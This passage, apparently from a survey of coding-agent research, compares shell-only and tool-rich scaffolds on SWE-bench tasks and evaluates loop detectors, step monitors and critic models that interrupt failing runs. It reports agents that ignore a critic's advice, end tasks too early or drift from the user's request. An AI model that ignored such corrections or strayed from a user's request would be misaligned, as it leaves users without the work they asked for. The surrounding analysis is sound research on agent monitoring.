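Let $r(m, t)$ be the share of tasks that model $m$ resolves with tools $t$. The effect of special tools on that model is

$$\Delta(m) = r(m, \text{special tools}) - r(m, \text{shell only})$$

The two setups need the same model version, reasoning effort, tasks, instructions, limits on steps and spending, and rules for dropping old output. A difference in any of these could account for part of the gap.

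Fan and colleagues came close to this standard when they removed the dedicated commands from a single scaffold. They measured a $\Delta$ of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and −3.6 points for Nemotron-3 550B, so the effect of tools depends on the model. They also removed the editing commands, so the 23.2 points aren't all due to navigation.

SWE-Explore isolates navigation better because the agents only had to return the relevant code. When every agent used the same model, the shell-only mini-SWE-agent reached almost as many of the core files as the other four general agents.

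Some failures come from the combination of tools and model, so even a perfect experiment couldn't attribute them to only one. Suppose an agent in a plain shell prints 15 lines of a 60-line function and misses the faulty line. A developer could prevent this mistake either by adding a command that returns whole functions or by getting the model to print all 60 lines.

### How far scaffolds differ

Comparisons of whole scaffolds are more common than experiments on single tools, and they change many things at once. Rombaut read the source code and found that OpenHands has a command for reading files but none for searching, so the model searches through the shell. Moatless Tools has six search commands, including separate ones for classes, functions, code snippets and file names.

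AutoCodeRover gives its model eight commands during the search phase, none of which can edit a file or run code. The model describes each lookup in words, and a second model call turns the description into a structured command. In the next phase, the model writes the patch without any search commands. If the patch depends on a function that the search missed, the model can't look it up at that point, so the scaffold itself can turn an incomplete search into a wrong patch.

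Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a full context window. The version of mini-swe-agent that Rombaut examined crashes. OpenCode first removes command results older than the most recent 40,000 tokens, then writes a summary. Gemini CLI writes a summary, then makes another model call to check whether it lost anything important. A comparison of OpenCode with mini-swe-agent is therefore partly a comparison of how they manage context.

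The model may not stay fixed either. SWE-agent can switch models when it retries a task, and Codex CLI uses four models for different jobs. Rombaut proposes experiments that vary one part at a time, such as running the same tools in a different loop.

### A plain shell against special tools

Yang and colleagues ran the first well-known comparison in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 54 of the 300 Lite tasks (18.0%) with SWE-agent's commands and 33 (11.0%) with a shell alone. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average cost of a resolved task was $1.67 with the commands and $1.46 without them. Both agents had an example of a solved task in their prompt. Without that example, the shell-only agent resolved 7.3% of the tasks.

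However, most of the gap probably comes from editing. When Yang and colleagues removed only SWE-agent's edit command, the agent resolved 10.3% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the shell alone. Removing only the special search commands lowered the full agent's rate by 2.3 points. The comparison is much better evidence that GPT-4 Turbo needed a good way to edit files than that agents need special navigation tools, although it is often cited as proof that they do.

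Later models do far better with just a shell. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects results on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (shell only) | SWE-agent with tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |

The gap seems to narrow with the stronger model, but the results come from separate submissions and, according to the survey, are not perfectly controlled. Mehtiyev and Assunção give 66.6% for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which would reduce the second gap to 1.7 points. The two sources probably refer to different submissions, and which one is used matters more than the apparent trend. The survey also lists 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus, but that row mixes versions 4 and 4.5, so it can't be used for a comparison.

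*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) provides a better test. It ran three open-weight models on the same 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, is shell-only and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add commands for reading, searching and editing, and have no time limit per command.

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the scaffold hardly affected the share of tasks solved. Only one of the six comparisons for these two models was significant, a 1.7-point difference between Kimi K3 in Pi and in OpenCode. Both scaffolds have special tools, so this difference is not evidence about the shell.

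The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. Inkling did well in OpenCode, which also has special tools, so the problem seems to be specific to Pi, and the result isn't simply evidence that the shell is better.

The scaffold had a larger effect on token use for one of the models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Special tools can therefore halve the tokens used per solved task without solving more tasks, but a developer can't count on that saving with another model.

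In each combination of model and scaffold, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run. Harder tasks probably explain part of this. But the pattern appears in all three scaffolds, which suggests that a poor tool isn't the main reason failing agents keep going. If it were, the pattern should be weaker in some scaffolds.

### The same models in three scaffolds

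These results count solved tasks and don't show whether the failures were navigation failures. Kim and colleagues come closer with TRAJEVAL, which they applied to five models in SWE-agent, OpenHands and the shell-only LiveSWEAgent. Adding up the Search and Read failures, where the agent never saw enough of the right code, gives these counts for SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the published shares:

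| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | LiveSWEAgent (shell only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 of 163 failures | 23 of 158 | 30 of 176 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27 of 162 | 30 of 204 | 46 of 214 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62 of 249 | 68 of 276 | 116 of 363 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37 of 187 | 39 of 196 | 133 of 238 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 52 of 231 | 58 of 278 | 246 of 386 |

All five models had more navigation failures with only a shell, but the increase varied widely. The two GPT-5 models and Qwen3-235B still failed mostly by writing wrong patches, which made up 57.6% to 67.6% of their failures in LiveSWEAgent. Qwen3-Coder-480B failed most often by not reading the right function (40.3%). Qwen3-Coder-30B failed most often by not finding the file (33.4%), but wrong patches accounted for only one fewer run (33.2%).

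A model's skill at navigating with only a shell is partly separate from its overall strength, so stronger models don't always depend less on special tools. With SWE-agent's tools, Qwen3-Coder-480B resolved 61.2% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5-mini (60.4%) and far more than Qwen3-235B (45.0%). But its navigation failures more than tripled in the shell-only scaffold, while those of the other two models less than doubled.

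The models' habits may partly explain the difference. In OpenHands, GPT-5 used the shell about ten times as often as the command for reading files (9,418 calls against 952), while Qwen3-Coder-480B used the two more evenly (10,304 against 7,930). Removing the reading command therefore changes little for GPT-5 but takes away one of Qwen3-Coder-480B's main tools. However, Qwen3-235B also used the reading command a lot, and it coped better without it than Qwen3-Coder-480B did, so habits can't explain everything.

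Qwen3-Coder-480B also saw little code at a time in the shell. Its commands returned an average of 152 tokens, or about 15 lines, while SWE-agent's view command returned 715 tokens per call to the same model. An agent that reads 15 lines at a time can easily miss the relevant function even after opening the right file. GPT-5 received an average of 528 tokens per shell command and finished in about 13 commands per task, less than half as many as it used in SWE-agent.

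Part of the increase may come from how TRAJEVAL identifies viewed files. In LiveSWEAgent, the shell-only scaffold, it counts a file as viewed when the agent uses `cat`, `head`, `vim` or `sed`. In SWE-agent, it also counts `grep`. TRAJEVAL could therefore miss cases where an agent in LiveSWEAgent reads a function by printing it with `grep` and some lines of context.

The total number of failures is less sensitive to this problem. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, navigation failures rose by 96 between SWE-agent and LiveSWEAgent, but the total number of failures analyzed rose by only 51. On net, about half of the increase in navigation failures came from other failure categories rather than from solved tasks. Each scaffold also ran with its own default budget, so the comparison keeps the model and tasks fixed but not the budget.

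A specialized tool can also cause failures. In OpenHands, only 63.2% of GPT-5-mini's calls to the file-reading command succeeded, compared with 99.9% of its calls to SWE-agent's view command. Kim and colleagues suspect that the OpenHands failures come from a problem with file paths.

GPT-5's advantage in a shell shrinks on unfamiliar code. On the multilingual PolyBench Verified, GPT-5 had 114 navigation failures in OpenHands, 125 in SWE-agent and 171 in LiveSWEAgent. The counting problem applies here too, but the total number of GPT-5 failures analyzed also rose, from 202 in OpenHands to 239 in LiveSWEAgent.

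### How model, scaffold and effort change the route

Badertdinov and Golubev studied agents' behavior rather than their failures. They analyzed 143,209 trajectories from 125 setups, each a model with its scaffold and settings, and used fixed rules to label each command by type, such as search, file read, edit or test.

The model's effect can be seen in 60 pairs of setups, where each pair had the same scaffold but different models, and overall success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the 60 pairs (96.7%), the two setups differed clearly on at least three of six measures, which included the number of actions and the share spent on exploring. As a control, the runs of a single setup were split into random halves, and the halves differed that much in only 0.8% of cases. So the model strongly affects the agent's trajectory even when the tools are the same and the success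 rates are nearly the same.

The task ytmusicapi-909 shows how much two models can differ when they use the same tools. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked in the same shell-based scaffold, and each resolved the task in all five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions per run, including 25.4 for exploring and reading. It limited the output of its searches, for instance by cutting `grep` results to 20 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6 actions, including 4.6 for exploring and reading, and in one of these it requested 800 lines of a file. A rule that counts long series of reads could flag Claude Opus 5's runs but never GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though both models resolved the task every time.

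The scaffold mainly changed which commands the agent used. With Claude Opus 4.7, dedicated read commands made up 5.5% of file reads in a SWE-agent-like scaffold and 90.5% in Claude Code. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort show that the amount of reading changed much less:

| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | SWE-agent-like scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 33.2 | 39.8 |
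| File reads as a share of actions | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Reads that used `sed -n` (a line range in the shell) | 61.0% | 2.8% |

The agent switched from a shell command to a dedicated one but read about as much as before. If this holds for other models, changing their tools probably won't stop them from reading too much or too little.

Higher reasoning effort made runs longer even when the tools stayed the same. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions per run at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting, while file reads stayed at 26 to 28% of all actions. With Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% at low effort to 66.8% at the highest. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different amounts of exploration if they use different effort settings.

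Only the 60 model pairs have matched success rates. The comparisons of scaffolds and effort levels show that behavior changed, but not whether the change helped. Even in the matched pairs, the two models may have solved different tasks. The labels are also imperfect, agreeing with the consensus of six language models on the main type of action in 82.4% of cases and on how an agent read a file in 96.6%.

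### Better interfaces or better models

Yang and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are a new kind of user and need interfaces built for them, with tools that return short, clear output. Fan and colleagues' result for Mistral-Medium-3.5, Kim and colleagues' results for the two Qwen3-Coder models, and the lower cost of Kimi K3 in Pi all fit this argument well.

The opposing view is that special interfaces made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve about as many tasks with a shell as with special tools, and Nemotron-3 550B did slightly better without them. Every model has also seen a great deal of shell usage in training, and a scaffold with one tool has fewer parts that can fail. One special reading command, for example, rejected more than a third of GPT-5-mini's calls.

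The two views conflict less than they seem to, because newer models often recreate the old interface with shell commands. In the SWE-agent-like scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n` for 6.9% of its file reads, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%. Printing a chosen range of lines with `sed -n` works much as the 2024 file viewer did, and cutting `grep` output to 20 lines replaces the limit on matches. Short, well-chosen output still matters, but a strong model can produce it without help from the scaffold.

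This suggests a rough division of the five failures. Exhaustive searching, scrolling and overlapping reads depend heavily on how the tools return results, so either a better tool or a better command from the model can prevent them. Choosing the wrong code and stopping at the wrong time depend more on the model's judgement, and they persist when the tools change. Losing track of code falls in between, because the scaffold controls what stays in the context and the model's behaviour determines how it is used.

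The safest conclusion is that developers need to test a tool set with the model that will use it. A shell is a reasonable default for a strong model on familiar Python code, but it is riskier for a cheaper model or a multilingual repository.

The evidence for particular tool features is uneven, and much of it comes from one model in 2024:

| Failure | Features that worsen it | Features that reduce it | Strength of the evidence |
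|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or exhaustive searching | Stepping through matches one at a time; printing code without line numbers | One short list of all matches; instructions to state a hypothesis before each search | Moderate against stepping through matches (GPT-4 Turbo only); moderate for the instructions; mixed for structural search |
| Scrolling and overlapping reads | Very small windows; whole long files; line ranges with no sign of where a function ends | A window of about 100 lines; outlines and whole-function views | Moderate against whole files (GPT-4 Turbo only); weak on small windows; outlines and whole-function views lack a direct test |
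| Opening or editing the wrong code | Ranking text by keywords; a shell-only scaffold with some models | Looking up functions by name; following calls between functions | Good against keyword ranking alone; moderate on shell-only scaffolds; weak for name lookup and call graphs |
| Stopping too early or too late | Step or cost limits set for older models; commands sent as ordinary text | Automatic submission at the limit; native function calling; prescribed workflows | Moderate that automatic submission saves a few runs; weak for the rest, because other things changed too |
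| Losing track of code already viewed | Dropping results too soon; summaries or helper reports that omit details | Masking old results after a suitable delay; pruning irrelevant lines | Good that masking and pruning save tokens; weak that they raise the share of tasks resolved |

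## Detecting and interrupting a failing run

A scaffold handles every command and result, so it can check for trouble while the agent is working. After each step, a monitor can compare the latest action with earlier ones, count the steps since the last edit, or check whether the agent has skipped a stage such as testing. If the monitor flags a problem, the scaffold can add a warning to the record, delete the last step and have the model choose again, or end the run.

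The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An unnecessary warning adds a few dozen tokens. Deleting a good step wastes a model call and may remove text the agent needed, and ending a healthy run loses a task the agent might have resolved.

### Loop detectors

OpenHands includes a loop detector that is on by default and can halt a run. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, a page of its documentation, the detector reads everything since the user's last message and looks for five patterns:

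| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | 4 times |
| The same action produces an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two different pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window overflows | Repeatedly (no number given) |

Two actions count as the same only if the tool, the content of the command and the agent's thought all match. Such a strict rule should rarely stop a healthy run, but it misses most of the navigation failures described so far. Taken literally, it would not match four identical `grep` commands if the agent worded its thought differently each time. It would also miss reworded queries and overlapping line ranges.

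*Doom Loop Detection* describes a more adjustable detector from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models. By default, two calls match if all their inputs are the same, but developers can change what counts as a match. For example, comparing only file paths would catch overlapping reads, but it would also flag an agent that reads a long file one section at a time. The detector can block a call, stop the run or just record the loop. It can also switch to a stronger model for the next turn and then return to the cheaper one, which may help when a model keeps looping despite warnings. The detector is off by default.

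### Graphectory's monitoring experiment

Liu and colleagues tested whether interrupting a run helps the agent resolve its task. They built a monitor into SWE-agent that updates Graphectory's graph of the run after every step and checks it for three kinds of trouble:

| Trouble | What triggers the rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | The agent edits before localizing the bug, or skips validation after an edit | Deletes the last step and names the skipped phase |
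| Oscillation | The agent repeats an action or a cycle of actions without progress | Deletes the last step and tells the agent to summarize what is failing and choose one decisive next step |
| Stagnation | The agent stays in one phase too long, for example by taking five or more navigation steps without an edit | Keeps the last step and adds a warning that the agent may be stuck |

When the monitor deletes a step, it removes the thought, the command and the result, so the model continues from the earlier record plus the monitor's message. For instance, if an agent tries to submit an untested patch, the monitor blocks the submission and gives the agent another chance to run a test. After a stagnation warning, the monitor keeps the step because no single action is clearly at fault and the agent may need what it has read.

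The experiment started from 153 tasks with troubled runs, counted separately for each model. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent on them three times without the monitor and kept the 86 tasks on which the trouble persisted in at least two runs. They then ran the agent on those 86 with the monitor switched on. Each cell gives the result without the monitor, then with it:

| Model | Tasks | Resolved | Average steps | Runs with oscillation | Runs with a plan violation |
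|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

The monitor makes no model calls and adds less than 10 milliseconds. Plan violations fell less than oscillation did. Liu and colleagues suspect that a message about a loop gives the agent a clear correction, whereas an agent that treats its patch as finished may submit it untested despite the warning.

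### Whether monitoring caused the gain

The percentages correspond to 9 resolved tasks without the monitor and 19 with it. (Devstral's monitored results fit a total of 45 tasks rather than 46, so one run seems to be missing.) The gain of ten tasks is about two standard errors, which would be fair evidence if resolved tasks had been counted the same way with and without the monitor.

Resolved tasks were counted differently with and without the monitor. Without it, a task counted as resolved only if every repeated run that showed the trouble resolved it, while the monitored agent apparently needed just one success. Suppose the monitor had no effect and any single run had a 22% chance of resolving its task. If the runs were independent, both of two runs would succeed on about 5% of tasks ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). If the same tasks succeeded every time, the figure would stay at 22%. The reported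 10.5% without the monitor lies between these values, so the counting rule alone could have produced the whole gain.

Liu and colleagues also did not compare the monitor with a plain retry on equal terms. This matters because on 67 of the 153 tasks in their selection step, the trouble appeared in at most one of the three reruns, so starting again often removed it. They don't report how many of those reruns resolved the task. A fair test would give each of the remaining 86 tasks the same number of fresh runs with and without the monitor, and count every run separately.

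The drop in oscillation is partly an artifact of the method, because the monitor deletes the repeated step from both the record and the graph. If the step counts also omit deleted steps, they overstate the saving, since the model had already produced those steps. The shorter runs are still more convincing than the higher success rates. Devstral's average fell by 60 steps, and a fresh run without the monitor would probably also have been long, because the problem had recurred in at least two of three runs.

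It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in navigation. In one of the unmonitored Devstral runs from the main study, the agent tried to edit `utils.py` 183 times until it reached its cost limit. The oscillation rule would catch these repeated edits as well as repeated searches. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the three rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning after five navigation steps helps, hurts or has no effect.

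### Restoring an earlier edit

A monitor can also protect work the agent has already done. Kim and colleagues propose saving a copy of the code whenever an edit passes the tests, so that the scaffold can restore it if the agent later breaks the fix. This targets part of Coherence Collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code and then loses its progress.

The evidence for automatic saving comes from the five SWE-agent runs, described earlier, in which an intermediate edit exactly matched the reference patch and passed the benchmark's tests. But Kim and colleagues found those edits by comparing every run with the reference patch, and they did not rerun any agent with automatic saving. The five runs are only 0.5% of the 914 failures in which the agent had reached the right functions. Adding the 25 nearly exact edits would raise the possible recoveries to 30, or 3.3%, but they could not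 test those 25 reliably because the reconstructed patches did not always apply cleanly.

In real use, the scaffold would need another way to recognize a good edit. Kim and colleagues suggest tests, but a project's existing tests may all pass before the bug is fixed, so passing them doesn't show that an edit worked. The benchmark has extra tests that fail until the bug is fixed, but a new issue usually comes without them. The agent can write such a test itself, but that test may be wrong. In the SymPy example described earlier, OpenHands passed its own tests with a patch that failed the benchmark's, so a saved copy would have preserved the wrong fix.

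Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after every relevant edit could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs. They suggest starting with a check that takes less computation, such as a small model that predicts which edits are worth testing. Saving a copy of the code without running any tests takes far less computation, but the scaffold must then select which copy to submit.

### Agreement among models

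Kim and colleagues' other remedy is a message confirming that the agent has opened a relevant file. They first tested an ideal version, in which the scaffold sent the message whenever GPT-5 viewed a file that the reference patch changes. The message appeared on 490 of the 500 Verified tasks, and GPT-5 resolved 23 more tasks with it, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Even perfect confirmation therefore helped with only a small part of GPT-5's failures, as one would expect if the model usually finds the right file anyway.

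The version without the reference patch counted a file as relevant if at least three of six other models had viewed it in their own runs on the same task. This version produced the uncertain gain of 3.0 points discussed earlier (p = 0.08), which is net of some lost tasks.

The losses have a likely explanation. With a threshold of three models, only about half of the flagged files were in the reference patch, so the message sometimes encouraged the agent to edit the wrong file. A stricter threshold would flag fewer wrong files but miss more of the right ones:

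| Models that must have viewed the file | Flagged files that the patch changes | Patch's files that are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 35.2% | 95.5% |
| 3 of 6 | 52.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 6 | 66.8% | 91.5% |
| 5 of 6 | 75.6% | 86.2% |

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5 only with a threshold of three. A threshold of four looks better, since it loses little coverage and removes many of the false confirmations.

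The method is expensive for a gain of this size, because six other models have to attempt the task first. Spending the same money on several GPT-5 runs and a way to choose the best patch may well help more. Models may also agree less often in a private repository, whose fixes they can't have learned in training.

### Critics that correct a run midway

A critic is a second model that reads the record of a run and comments on it. Unlike a fixed rule, it can judge whether a command makes sense for the task. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that Meta added to its internal coding assistant. The scaffold sends the critic the record so far at regular intervals (every five steps in one experiment), and the agent keeps working in the meantime. If the critic finds a problem, the scaffold adds the critic's advice to the record, where the agent can read it but the user can't.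 If an agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, for example, the critic advises it to use the copy already in its history.

Navigation problems were a minority of the misbehavior in agent runs at Meta. A language model classified 29.2% of about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use as containing misbehavior. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of runs, misused tools in 14.0% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), so a newer model doesn't necessarily loop less.

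Another model then judged from the next 15 steps whether the agent had recovered:

| Type of trouble | Recovered, runs with one intervention | Recovered, runs with several |
|---|---|---|
| Loops and other reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool failures | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Departures from the user's request | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The 90% figure that Nanda and colleagues emphasize exaggerates what the critic achieved. An agent that doesn't recover is likely to receive a second intervention, which moves its run out of the first column. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases in which the advice arrived after the agent had corrected itself.

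A comparison with a control group gives a more modest result. The critic checked runs in both groups but gave advice in only one. It found misbehavior in 18.6% of checks without advice and 15.1% with advice, a reduction of about a fifth. The reported p-value (0.00003) was calculated as if every check were independent, but each run contributed about five checks.

Nanda and colleagues also ran a 15-day trial with the critic running on half of the assistant's traffic. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that could have been chance (p = 0.07). These averages include the many sessions that the critic never interrupted, so the effect on troubled sessions was presumably larger.

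The trial did not measure whether the code was correct. Nanda and colleagues also don't report the cost of the critic's model calls, so readers can't calculate the net saving in money from the tokens saved. The critic reads the whole record each time it runs, which could easily cost more than the agent saves unless the critic uses a cheaper model or runs infrequently.

When team members examined a sample of runs that did not recover after advice, they found that the agent had ignored the advice in 37% and ended the task too early in 22%. When an agent had drifted from the user's request, correcting it was justified, but the advice sometimes led it to stop and interrupt the user with a question.

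*SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a trained critic earlier, during the agent model's training. The test result at the end of a long run doesn't show which steps helped, so the critic scores intermediate steps against a rubric, and the scores form part of the training signal. This is meant to prevent bad steps rather than interrupt them, which would avoid the delay of running a critic alongside the agent.

### False alarms and silent failures

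Useful exploration can look like stagnation. In the DeepSeek-V3 run on django-10973, the agent reached the right file at step 6 and made a correct edit at step 7. A five-step rule would have triggered a warning about possible stagnation just before the agent opened that file. The strongest agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison made their first edit at about step 9, so the same rule could interrupt many of their ordinary runs.

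Longer thresholds still flag successful runs. Shu and colleagues' rule triggers after ten searches or reads in a row, yet about two thirds of the runs that triggered it resolved their task. A scaffold that ended runs at that point would stop about two successful runs for every failed one.

A milder response can still be worthwhile. Let $f$ be the share of flagged runs that would fail if left alone, $g$ the chance that the intervention rescues such a run, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a run that would have succeeded. The intervention increases the number of resolved tasks when

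$$f g > (1-f) h$$

For the ten-step rule, $f$ is about 0.34, so a warning has to be almost twice as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a good one. Nobody has measured $g$ and $h$ for that rule. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with agreement among models, GPT-5 resolved 39 of the 170 tasks it had previously failed ($g \approx 0.23$) and failed 24 of the 330 it had previously resolved ($h \approx 0.07$). Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. Confirming a file may also disrupt an agent less than telling it to stop searching.

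Other failures trigger no alarm. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of the quality of agents' working processes, 54.9% of failed runs began by following a process known to work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that repeated nothing and skipped no stage but worked from the claim that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. A loop detector can't find that error. A critic might, but it would have to check the claim against the repository, and false claims are common in successful runs too.

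Even a correct diagnosis may come too late. In the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble typically came a few steps after the point from which the agent never recovered. A monitor that relies on such signs may therefore have to return the agent to an earlier state, because deleting only the latest step would leave the original mistake in place.
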